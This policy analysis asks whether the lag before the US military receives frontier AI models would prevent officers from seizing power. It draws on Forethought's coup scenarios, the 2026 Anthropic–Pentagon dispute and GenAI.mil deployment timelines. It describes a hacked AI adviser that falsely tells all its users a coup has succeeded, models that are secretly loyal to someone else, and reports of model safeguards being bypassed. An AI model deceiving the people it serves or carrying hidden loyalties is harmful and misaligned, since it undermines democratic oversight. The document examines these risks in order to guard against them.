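The laboratory also decides when the 30 days begin, because they run from the model's release. If it kept a model to itself for a year, the department could meet its target and still install the model 13 months after the laboratory began using it. If the laboratory never released the model, the department would have no deadline. The problem would not show up in the gap that Trump ordered agencies to close either, because neither the public nor the government's staff would have the model. Forethought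 expects laboratories to hold back skills such as cyber offence and weapons design for longest, so the rule would help least with the models that matter most for a seizure of power.

Trump's broader promise of the most advanced models "without delay" is not tied to public release, so officials could read it as covering unreleased models too. Some agencies may not need to wait for the 30-day clock. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before the public could.

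## The case that a lag would not prevent a military seizure

Even if the Pentagon's push for speed fails and field forces keep getting new models two years or more after the laboratories do, the delay might not keep officers from seizing power, for four reasons. Those with earlier access might not use their head start. Companies and presidents might have to wait for the same weapons as the officers. Officers might need less from AI to seize power than a company would. And a government can try to take a laboratory's AI.

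### A head start that nobody uses

A lag postpones the danger of a military seizure without reducing it if the government and its defences stay the same in the meantime. In the slow-adoption example, a laboratory has a model for 27 months before a field unit can act with it. If the laboratory's executives spend those months selling subscriptions and the president spends them on other business, officers will have the model in month 28 and face the same government with the same defences.

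This is quite likely to happen. Forethought suggests that many possible plotters are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find themselves with an easy chance. So the protection has to come mainly from someone using the time to build defences, as a simple product shows:

chance that officers have an opening = chance that nobody seized power earlier × chance that defences are still too weak

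Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a company or president seizes power during the head start and, if neither does, a 50% chance that the state fixes its defences in time. The probability that officers get an opportunity to seize power is then 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%. If nobody fixed the defences, it would be 95%.

The best reply is that the laboratory and its closest customers keep their lead. By the time officers can use a two-year-old model, those groups have much newer ones. A government that guards its networks with the newer models may be safe even if nobody planned for a coup. But the people who defend an army's networks may get their models on the army's schedule, in which case their AI would be no newer than the plotters'.

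There is some evidence that governments will use a lead to strengthen defences. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after another company said it had got around Mythos's safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported an administration official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That is well within the ten-month head start in even the fast-adoption example. The department later withdrew the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong hands.

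Repairs of this kind protect against hackers, and a general who already has the right to use a command network doesn't need to hack it. Stopping a general requires rules about command. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders should pass through several officials or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. It wants these rules in place by the time AI can first meaningfully help with a coup. A country could use its whole head start to fix software and still not have adopted these rules.

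### Waiting for the same robots

Slow fielding delays a company or a president as long as it delays the officers on three of Forethought's four routes, the exception being the secret build-up of force. The table uses the slow-adoption example and counts months from the laboratory's first use of a decisive model. It assumes that the president demands access after one month and that officers can use the model for office work as soon as it reaches their network.

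| What the plotter would do | Earliest start for a company | Earliest start for a president | Earliest start for officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the state's autonomous weapons against it | Month 27 | Month 27 | Month 27 |
| Build up a force in secret | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 9 |
| Use the powers of office to remove legal checks | Not available | Month 1 | Not available |

In the first row, the lead gives nobody an earlier start, only more time to influence whom the weapons will obey.

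The second row is the main exception, and a supporter of the timing argument would rely on it. Building an army is normally slow and visible because it takes many people. Forethought expects that AI from a single project could eventually contribute more thinking to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

In Forethought's example, a company automates its research and then its physical work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots across the country. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Everyone can see most of this build-up, and only the factories' conversion to weapons production comes as a surprise.

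However, this route needs AI that can run factories, robots that can replace workers, and enough time to build those robots in large numbers. A company with only a very good model would have to wait for all of this. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that a laboratory would strike soon after training a decisive model, but it gets weaker as robots become common in industry.

It is also weak against presidents, because of the third row. Forethought describes a head of state who puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps the best models for himself. He uses them to win elections, watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents, then finds a pretext for emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature, all without needing robot soldiers. Slow fielding would hold back most attempts by companies to seize power, but a president could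 still seize it before military officers did.

### Officers who need less from AI

None of the 227 successful coups that Powell and Thyne counted depended on AI. Officers begin with troops, weapons, secure communications and the right to give orders, while a company begins with none of these. In a mature democracy, officers still lack other soldiers' belief that a coup would succeed. A company might need AI that can design weapons and run factories, but officers might need only enough AI to create that belief for a day.

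If so, the lag has to be compared with a second interval, the time between the arrival of AI good enough for officers and the arrival of AI good enough for a company. Ignoring the time that each would then need to carry out a plan, officers are ready first when

lag < date of AI good enough for a company − date of AI good enough for officers

In the slow-adoption example, a cyber headquarters that can act through software alone is nine months behind the laboratory. Suppose that in January 2028 the laboratory first has the AI that officers need to seize power. The officers could then use it in October. If the AI that a company needs to seize power arrives in January 2029, the officers are ready three months before the company despite their lag. If it arrives in April 2028, the company is ready six months before the officers.

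Nobody knows how long this interval would be. Forethought suggests that once AI can automate AI research, skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking may all appear at around the same time, which would make the interval short. The objection is therefore stronger if progress is gradual, because in a sudden acceleration even a few months' lag could make the officers too late to seize power first.

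Forethought's scenario of a corrupted AI adviser is the most developed example of officers seizing power without an automated army. Several companies sell AI advisers, and most personnel use the same one because it is the best. As tension with a foreign rival grows, some high-ranking officials become convinced that the civilian government will irreparably damage national security. These officials include the few officers cleared to use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

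These officers hack the adviser, which then tells all its users simultaneously that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy the main government buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the armed forces seriously opposes them.

The adviser replaces the broadcast that plotters traditionally make, and it could be more convincing. Soldiers may distrust a general on television, but they have used the adviser every day and mostly found it reliable. An officer who asks a colleague for a second opinion might get the same answer, because the colleague has just asked the same adviser.

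The difficulty with the scenario is that the plotters need to get their cyber abilities from somewhere, and Forethought simply assumes they have the necessary clearance. They would need far more than modest AI, since they must break into a system that the armed forces have every reason to guard. If the guards' tools are nine months newer than the plotters', the attempt will probably fail. If the cyber officers are among the first to get each new model, it hardly matters that an infantry brigade gets it two years later.

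Some military users already have permission to do such work with a frontier model. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the companies supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Department of War. This permission is not evidence that the models could break into a well-defended command system, but it does mean that a ban on military hacking was not the obstacle.

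Officers work inside the organisation that runs the finished adviser, and that position could be more useful for corrupting it than a company's lead, even if the company built it. Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts to its models, or alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. It would have to build in any disloyalty beforehand and get it past testing by the department and its cloud providers.

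The scenario also depends on nearly everyone using one adviser. Buying advisers from several suppliers would make it less likely. If two advisers gave different accounts of the coup, soldiers would have a reason to look for a third source. A trusted person with a working phone could also foil the coup, as Turkey's president helped to do in 2016.

### The Army and the atomic bomb

The timing argument assumes that laboratories will have a decisive capability first because they create it. A state can change this by putting its armed forces in charge of the work. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the programme to build an atomic bomb, from 1942 until a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the start of 1947. The Army tested the first bomb in July 1945, so a programme under military command had the most powerful weapon in the world for about a year and a half. No company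 had owned such a bomb before then.

The Manhattan Project is a clear exception to the idea that armed forces always get new technology last. But the government paid for an enormous new programme and gave it to the Army at an early stage, rather than taking the bomb from a company that had already built one. Today's frontier AI laboratories already have their own money, staff and customers, so a government that wanted to repeat the project would have to take them over or catch up with them. Forethought notes that a congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and thinks centralising development like this could give the winning project a lead of many years.

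The officers who ran the Manhattan Project worked for the elected government, and they gave it up when Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which placed atomic energy under civilian control. The Federation of American Scientists, which people from the project had founded the year before, supported the act, as Forethought notes in its policy proposals. This is an example of what a society can do with a delay, although in this case civilians used the time to take a capability away from the military.

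The Manhattan Project is good evidence that the military can be first to hold a decisive technology. But it is poor evidence that officers with decisive AI would be as harmless as those who had the atomic bomb, because the bomb is of little use for governing a country. It can destroy a capital, but it cannot occupy a ministry or persuade a brigade to stay in its barracks. Officers might act differently with a technology that was more useful at home.

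### What the government could force Anthropic to do

In 2026 the US government tried to force a frontier laboratory, Anthropic, to drop its restrictions on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of the models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

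The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argued that administrations of both parties had turned it into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. How much it lets a president demand from an AI company is less clear. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out the possibilities the day after Hegseth's threat:

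- **Going to the front of the queue.** The government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. This power is well established.
- **Forcing a company to take a contract, or allocating what it makes.** The wording is very broad, but the government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, and these powers are largely untested.

Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that much would depend on whether the government wanted an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same Claude model without the contract's limits on use, it could say that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the law arguably favoured the government on this point.

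Forcing the company to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. Retraining would also raise unsettled questions about free speech. Yet the Pentagon apparently wanted this. A senior defence official said the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

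Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made the company give way, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, instead of using the Act, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that it was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth still demanded that Anthropic keep supplying his department for up to six months while it changed suppliers, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful.

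Two federal courts have since disagreed about the blacklisting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond the procurement law Hegseth had cited. The judge remarked that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

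On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement law. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to hear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

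Both cases are about whether the government may exclude a laboratory, and they leave open whether it may force one to hand over or retrain a model. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the blacklisting while the case went on. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Judges who reason this way might also defer to a president who compelled a laboratory to do either in wartime.

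The Commerce Department issued the order that had the most immediate effect in 2026. Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to Mythos or Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had already refused a request from officials to pause the models. It took both offline the day the letter arrived, as Associated Press' *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported.

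The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. According to Lawfare, the administration said someone had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The letter shows that the government can very quickly stop a laboratory from distributing a model. It gave the armed forces nothing, but the government can use its power to block sales as a bargaining tool. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against laboratories that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Center for American Progress argues that the June controls had already turned the voluntary review of new models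 into what was effectively a licensing system.

A government will often not need to compel anyone. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and several of its rivals agreed to his terms. Compulsion matters most when one laboratory is far ahead of the others and refuses to sell, which is also when its lead would be most dangerous.

### Officers without a president behind them

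A president and his civilian appointees threatened or ordered these measures. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so a general who wanted to use them would have to persuade the civilian leadership to demand the model. The president could then have it at least as soon as the officers did. Government compulsion can therefore eliminate a laboratory's lead over the armed forces without giving officers a lead over the president.

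Officers acting alone could take a laboratory only by force, so they would have to start the coup before they had the AI that was supposed to make it succeed. They would also need soldiers to obey an obviously illegal order, which is the problem the AI was meant to solve. Even if they captured the laboratory, they would need its engineers, or others with the same skills, to keep its best models running.

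A more plausible danger is that the government lawfully obtains a powerful model for its armed forces, by purchase or compulsion, and a group of officers later misuses it. The laboratory could do very little about that misuse. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in contracts and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything, so only people inside the government could notice the misuse and stop it.

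Such a group would be limited to the models it already had. Anthropic replaces its deployed models with newly trained ones instead of updating them, so if the company stopped deliveries, the officers would keep the same model while the president and the laboratories moved on to better ones.

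## How long new models take to reach military networks

Officers who wanted to misuse AI could use only the models they had, so the age of those models matters. Measuring the access lag takes care, because an announcement, a security approval and actual use can be many months apart.

The table separates these events as far as the dates are known.

| Model | Public release | Unclassified military network | Secret and top-secret networks | Time from release |
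|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Unknown | Top secret: installed for testing by May 2024, approval unknown | 14 months to testing |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Unknown | Secret: announcement in November 2024 | 8 months to announcement |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Approval in September 2024 | Top secret: approval in January 2025. Secret: approval of the service in February 2025 | 4 months (unclassified), 8 (top secret) and 9 (secret) to approval |
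| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Available in April 2026 | Unknown | 4 months to availability |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Available in April 2026 | Unknown | 2 months to availability |
| GPT-5.4 | June 2026 or earlier | Available on 31 August 2026 | Unknown | At least 2 months to availability |
| GPT-5.6 | August 2026 or earlier | Promised "soon" on 31 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
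| Grok, version unknown | Unknown | Available on 31 August 2026 | In use by September 2026, level unknown | Unknown |

The lag looks shorter in 2026 than in 2024, but all the recent figures come from the unclassified network.

### The first models on classified clouds

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that fourteen months later, on 7 May 2024, Microsoft announced it had installed the model in a top-secret cloud with no connection to the internet. Pentagon officials could not use it yet because it lacked accreditation. DefenseScoop later said the installation was for testing.

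CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024) reported that Microsoft spent 18 months on development. This is the source of the 18-month delay sometimes quoted for GPT-4, but the figure can't be the time that passed after the model's release, because OpenAI had not yet released it 18 months before the announcement.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which handles security approvals for the department's cloud services, approved Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, for sensitive unclassified data in September 2024. It approved the service for secret data in early February 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft announced the top-secret approval, which came under a separate directive for the intelligence agencies, on 16 January 2025. The most sensitive network got the service a few weeks before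 the secret one, so a model does not have to be approved for each level in order.

By then 22 months had passed since GPT-4's release, and OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4o, was eight months old. According to DefenseScoop's *GPT-4o*, defence and intelligence agencies could now use the model for their most classified work. Claude also took about eight months to reach a secret network. Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 and announced in November, with the software firm Palantir, that the models were available on Palantir's secret-level systems.

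GPT-4o probably arrived sooner than GPT-4 because Microsoft had sought approval for a whole service rather than a single model, so much of the work was already done. A supplier with an approved service still has to test each new model, but it should not need to build and defend a new environment for it.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the only model. Michael promised that 3 million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

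The department already had its own chatbots, such as CamoGPT and SIPRGPT, some of them for classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). A defence official complained that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which the department was shutting down. But GenAI.mil reached people who had never used any of the older tools. On launch day, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and staff in one Army office wondered whether they had been hacked.

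The number of users rose quickly at first. Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public-sector business, said the portal had 500,000 within a week and 1 million within a month. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) put the number at 1.3 million for April, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million on 2 July. Growth then almost stopped, and on 31 August the Department of War still put the number at just over 1.7 million. After ChatGPT and Grok arrived, Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week.

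Most of these figures count unique users, so a sergeant who tried the portal once in December counts the same as an analyst who uses it all day. In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) described the portal's 1.5 million users as daily users. That is hard to reconcile with Harper's later report that about half a million people used the portal heavily.

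Not all of these users joined by choice. At the launch, Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their work immediately, though Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, later called the growth "organic" and said the department was not telling people how to use AI. In January the Navy required the use of GenAI.mil for generative AI work on sensitive unclassified data and told its commands to move there by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

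Half a million people came to the GenAI.mil portal in a week, so the department can offer a model to most of its workforce almost as soon as the model is on the portal. Most of the access lag comes earlier, while the supplier and the department prepare the model for the network.

### New suppliers and new versions

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Google's model was on GenAI.mil within five months. OpenAI's and xAI's models took more than 13 months, and Anthropic's Claude never became available there, although officials had said in December that it would.

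Grok went live later than the Pentagon had planned. The Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025 (Chu 2025, *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*). Officials gave early 2026 as the target (Department of War, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*), and Hegseth repeated the promise in a speech at SpaceX on 12 January 2026. Grok went live on 31 August, 231 days after the speech and 252 days after the agreement was announced.

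ChatGPT followed a similar course. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that it planned to make ChatGPT available on the platform. In mid-June it expected to launch in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT launched on 31 August, the same day as Grok, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected.

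Tucker found that security work explains part of the delay. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil "arduous". DISA builds the environment, which means finding computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model will draw on and anticipating what people will ask of it. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could escape.

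Google had a head start because its commercial cloud was already authorised for the portal's level of data, according to Google Cloud (2025). Dahut said Google could get new software accredited faster than its competitors because it served government customers from this cloud instead of building them separate data centres. She was promoting her own product, but the dates are consistent with her claim.

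ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's military edition, was already a version behind on its first day. Vincent reported that it opened with GPT-5.4 and that GPT-5.6, which a person familiar with the work called OpenAI's latest frontier model, would follow "soon". Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reports that federal users had been able to get GPT-5.4 through Amazon's government cloud since June. The model was therefore at least two months old when it reached the portal, and may have been considerably older. The department did not name the version of Grok, so that model's age is unknown. It is also unclear which version of Gemini the portal opened with in December.

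The best measurement of the delay comes from a Google update. Commercial customers got Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and GenAI.mil users got it in April, which Dahut told Nextgov was "only eight weeks behind". Some users had already used a preview for several weeks by then, so a few may have had the model about a month after its release.

The same update shows that dating a model's arrival by an advertisement can make the lag look much shorter than it was. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added Gemini 3 Flash alongside 3.1 Pro. Google had released 3 Flash to the public in December, about four months earlier. When 3 Flash was still Google's newest model, Google Cloud was already advertising it as part of Gemini for Government, the product that GenAI.mil runs.

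A model also goes on ageing after it arrives, until the next one replaces it. If updates come at regular intervals,

average age of the newest model on the network = access lag + half the time between updates

Suppose that each model arrives two months after its release and that updates come every four months, roughly the time between the portal's launch and the April update. The newest model available to staff is then between two and six months old, with an average age of four months. Cutting the lag to one month would reduce the average to three months. Keeping the two-month lag but updating every month would reduce it to two and a half. A rule about how quickly each model must arrive is therefore only part of keeping a network current, because the time between updates also matters.

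### Replacing Claude on classified systems

Because of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to replace a model it relied on, which is harder than updating one. Michael said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any single supplier might fall behind the frontier.

Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September.

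Eight days later, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he said all the work on the Maven Smart System, a military command system that runs on Palantir's software, had moved "months ago". Its users were by then using ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in praising the replacements.

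It is unclear whether the last tenth moved on time. Officials continued the migration despite the August ruling against the government, because the designation under the other procurement law still stood. After the appeals court upheld that designation in September, the department had no legal obligation to bring Claude back.

Six months is fast for a department that had waited 22 months after GPT-4's release for an approved OpenAI service on its top-secret cloud. Replacing a supplier is also much more work than updating a model. Other contractors had built Claude into their own products, and the department announced terms with eight companies for its classified networks only on 1 May, when almost a third of the 180 days had gone. But the project overran even with the defence secretary's personal backing and a fixed deadline. An ordinary change of supplier, without such senior backing, might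 well take longer.

The migration also suggests that office workers do not always get new models first. If Maven had moved to ChatGPT and Grok months before September, its users had them before users of the unclassified portal did. This is an inference, because Michael did not give a date for each model. But it fits the earlier case, in which the top-secret cloud got OpenAI's models before the secret cloud.

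If officials found that a model on classified networks was secretly loyal to someone else, they would want to remove it immediately. In 2026, removing most of one supplier's models took about half a year. Officials could have switched Claude off sooner in an emergency, but staff would have lost the tools they had come to depend on. The next replacement should be quicker because several suppliers are already installed.

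### The 30-day target

None of the 2026 models with a known lag reached the full portal within the target of 30 days after public release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at eight weeks, nearly twice the target. GPT-5.4 took at least two months and Gemini 3 Flash about four months. Only the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that the target may be within reach. If it lasted at least four weeks, some staff had access to the model within about 30 days of its public release.

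Hegseth made the 30-day timeline a criterion for future purchases, and the contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI date from six months before his memorandum, so no supplier broke a rule by being late. As of the end of August 2026, new models were still taking more than a month to reach military users, but they were arriving faster than before. In 2024, GPT-4o took four months just to get approval for unclassified use, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was available to users in half that time.

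The department's usual lag may be longer than eight weeks, because companies tend to publicize the dates they are proud of, and Dahut gave hers at a Google sales conference. Her figure was also for a supplier that was already on the portal. A new supplier would face the longer process that delayed OpenAI and xAI, and a banned one could not start it. If Anthropic were the first to train a decisive model, most of the armed forces could not install it until the government lifted its ban or lost in court, however short the lag was for other companies' models.

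Missing the target by a month makes little difference to the timing argument for field units. In the fast-adoption example, the access lag is one month and the laboratory has a 10-month head start over field units. A two-month access lag, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, raises the head start to 11 months, more than half of which is still fielding lag.

The access lag matters much more for a cyber headquarters that can act through software alone. With a laboratory lead of three months and an access lag of two, the headquarters would be five months behind. If classified networks still took eight months to get new models, as the top-secret cloud did with GPT-4o, it would be 11 months behind, the same as a field unit in the fast example. Military cyber operations depend on classified networks, whose access lag in 2026 is unknown.

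## What field forces have, in peace and in war

The fielding lag begins once a model is on a military network, and it can be long even for office work. In September 2026 a US official who used GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

The official complained about missing connections to other software, not about an old model. GenAI.mil had no application programming interface, which lets other software send work to a model. The official also could not use the model from an inbox or build agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using other programs. With only a chat window, a person has to copy each document in and each answer out by hand.

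The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and it reflects different models as well as different tools, since Claude was never available on the portal. But if even half of it comes from the tools, the department's staff would still be at a large disadvantage even if the department installed every new model on the day of its release.

There are some signs of change. In July the GenAI.mil task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents, so some people apparently had tools that the official still lacked two months later. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance for programmers took effect on 8 September, the same week as the official's complaint. Neither step shows that ordinary users of the portal now have programming access.

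People also need time to learn. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them practise what the official called "a different skill".

Software already approved for office networks may need a further security approval before it can be used in the field. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's study of how the services buy AI, puts the usual wait for a security approval at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. In the Army, approval for the office network does not cover the devices that units carry, which often have no connection to that network, so each setting needs its own assessment. If a model took two months to reach the office network and then waited three to six more for approval on field devices, it would be five to eight months old before a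 unit could begin training with it.

One service's test results also have no formal standing in another. If the Navy wanted an Air Force model that predicts engine failures, Navy testers would test it again from scratch, perhaps after relabelling their data. Courtney thought Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board would only partly help, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise.

### Inside the Maven Smart System

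A frontier model has had much better access to military data inside the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to use machine learning in intelligence work. It combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence from many agencies into one picture. Its users are mainly intelligence and operations staff, who use it to follow events and find targets. Palantir's software supplies the data and the screens, while the model searches and summarises the data and makes suggestions.

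During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used Maven with Claude to sift classified data as it came in. Together they suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, which sped up the campaign, according to a Washington Post account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). Hegseth told senators on 30 April that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. His answer did not specify how long anyone spent on each suggestion.

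This took nine years from the start of Project Maven, but no more than 18 months from November 2024, when Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was available on Palantir's secret-level systems. Replacing Claude was faster. Maven moved to other models after the March order to remove Claude and "months" before September 2026, which suggests that the change took about four months or less.

The difference arises because a headquarters does most of the work only once:

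fielding lag = time to build what surrounds the model + time to fit this model into it

The Pentagon had already connected Maven to its data and trained its users, so the first term was close to zero for the replacement models. The six months in the fast-adoption example may be too long for headquarters that use Maven. However, the migration shows only how long it takes to fit a model, and the models that replaced Claude may already have been public for some time when the migration began.

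Maven gives a headquarters better information and faster plans, but somebody still has to fire the weapons, and most of those weapons have crews.

### Drones ordered and drones delivered

The Pentagon has been much slower with hardware. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. It chose systems cheap enough for commanders to risk losing. Military units had only hundreds of them by the deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

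Hegseth had been more upbeat two months earlier. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* quoted his testimony that the programme had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. His testimony doesn't strictly conflict with the later account, since the programme could have made progress towards thousands while delivering only hundreds. The Department of War Office of Inspector General evaluated whether the chosen systems met the Pacific command's needs, but its report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), is classified, with no redacted version.

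Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could not meet such a timetable except in limited cases outside the normal budget rules. But the equipment made a large difference to the few units that got it. MeriTalk reported an official's account of an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. By May 2025 the commander counted Replicator's drones and munitions among his most lethal assets, although his brigade also had a long list of things to fix. The official thought the armed forces probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered.

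A larger effort, the Drone Dominance Program, followed in late 2025 with $1.1 billion to spend on small attack drones that fly into their targets. Its goal was more than 300,000 drones by 2027 according to DefenseScoop (2026), but more than 200,000 by January 2028 according to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Hegseth also wanted every squad to have such drones by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year (Breaking Defense, 2026).

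Drone deliveries started quickly and then slowed. In early March, after soldiers had tested drones from 25 companies at Fort Benning, an official promised 30,000 to military units over the next five months. By mid-June the department had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more, according to Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*. In August, after the five months had ended, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the manufacturers were short of parts. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the department still planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of its second competition.

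The largest published delivery figure is for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. In November the department said it had sent the command more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems during 2026. But more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest, roughly one system in 18, were just over 1,300 attack drones and about 100 surface and underwater vessels.

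Money alone will not remove the remaining delays. The Army asked for $726 million for small drones in its 2026 budget, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?*, and plans to put drones at every level from the squad to the division. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Defense Department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

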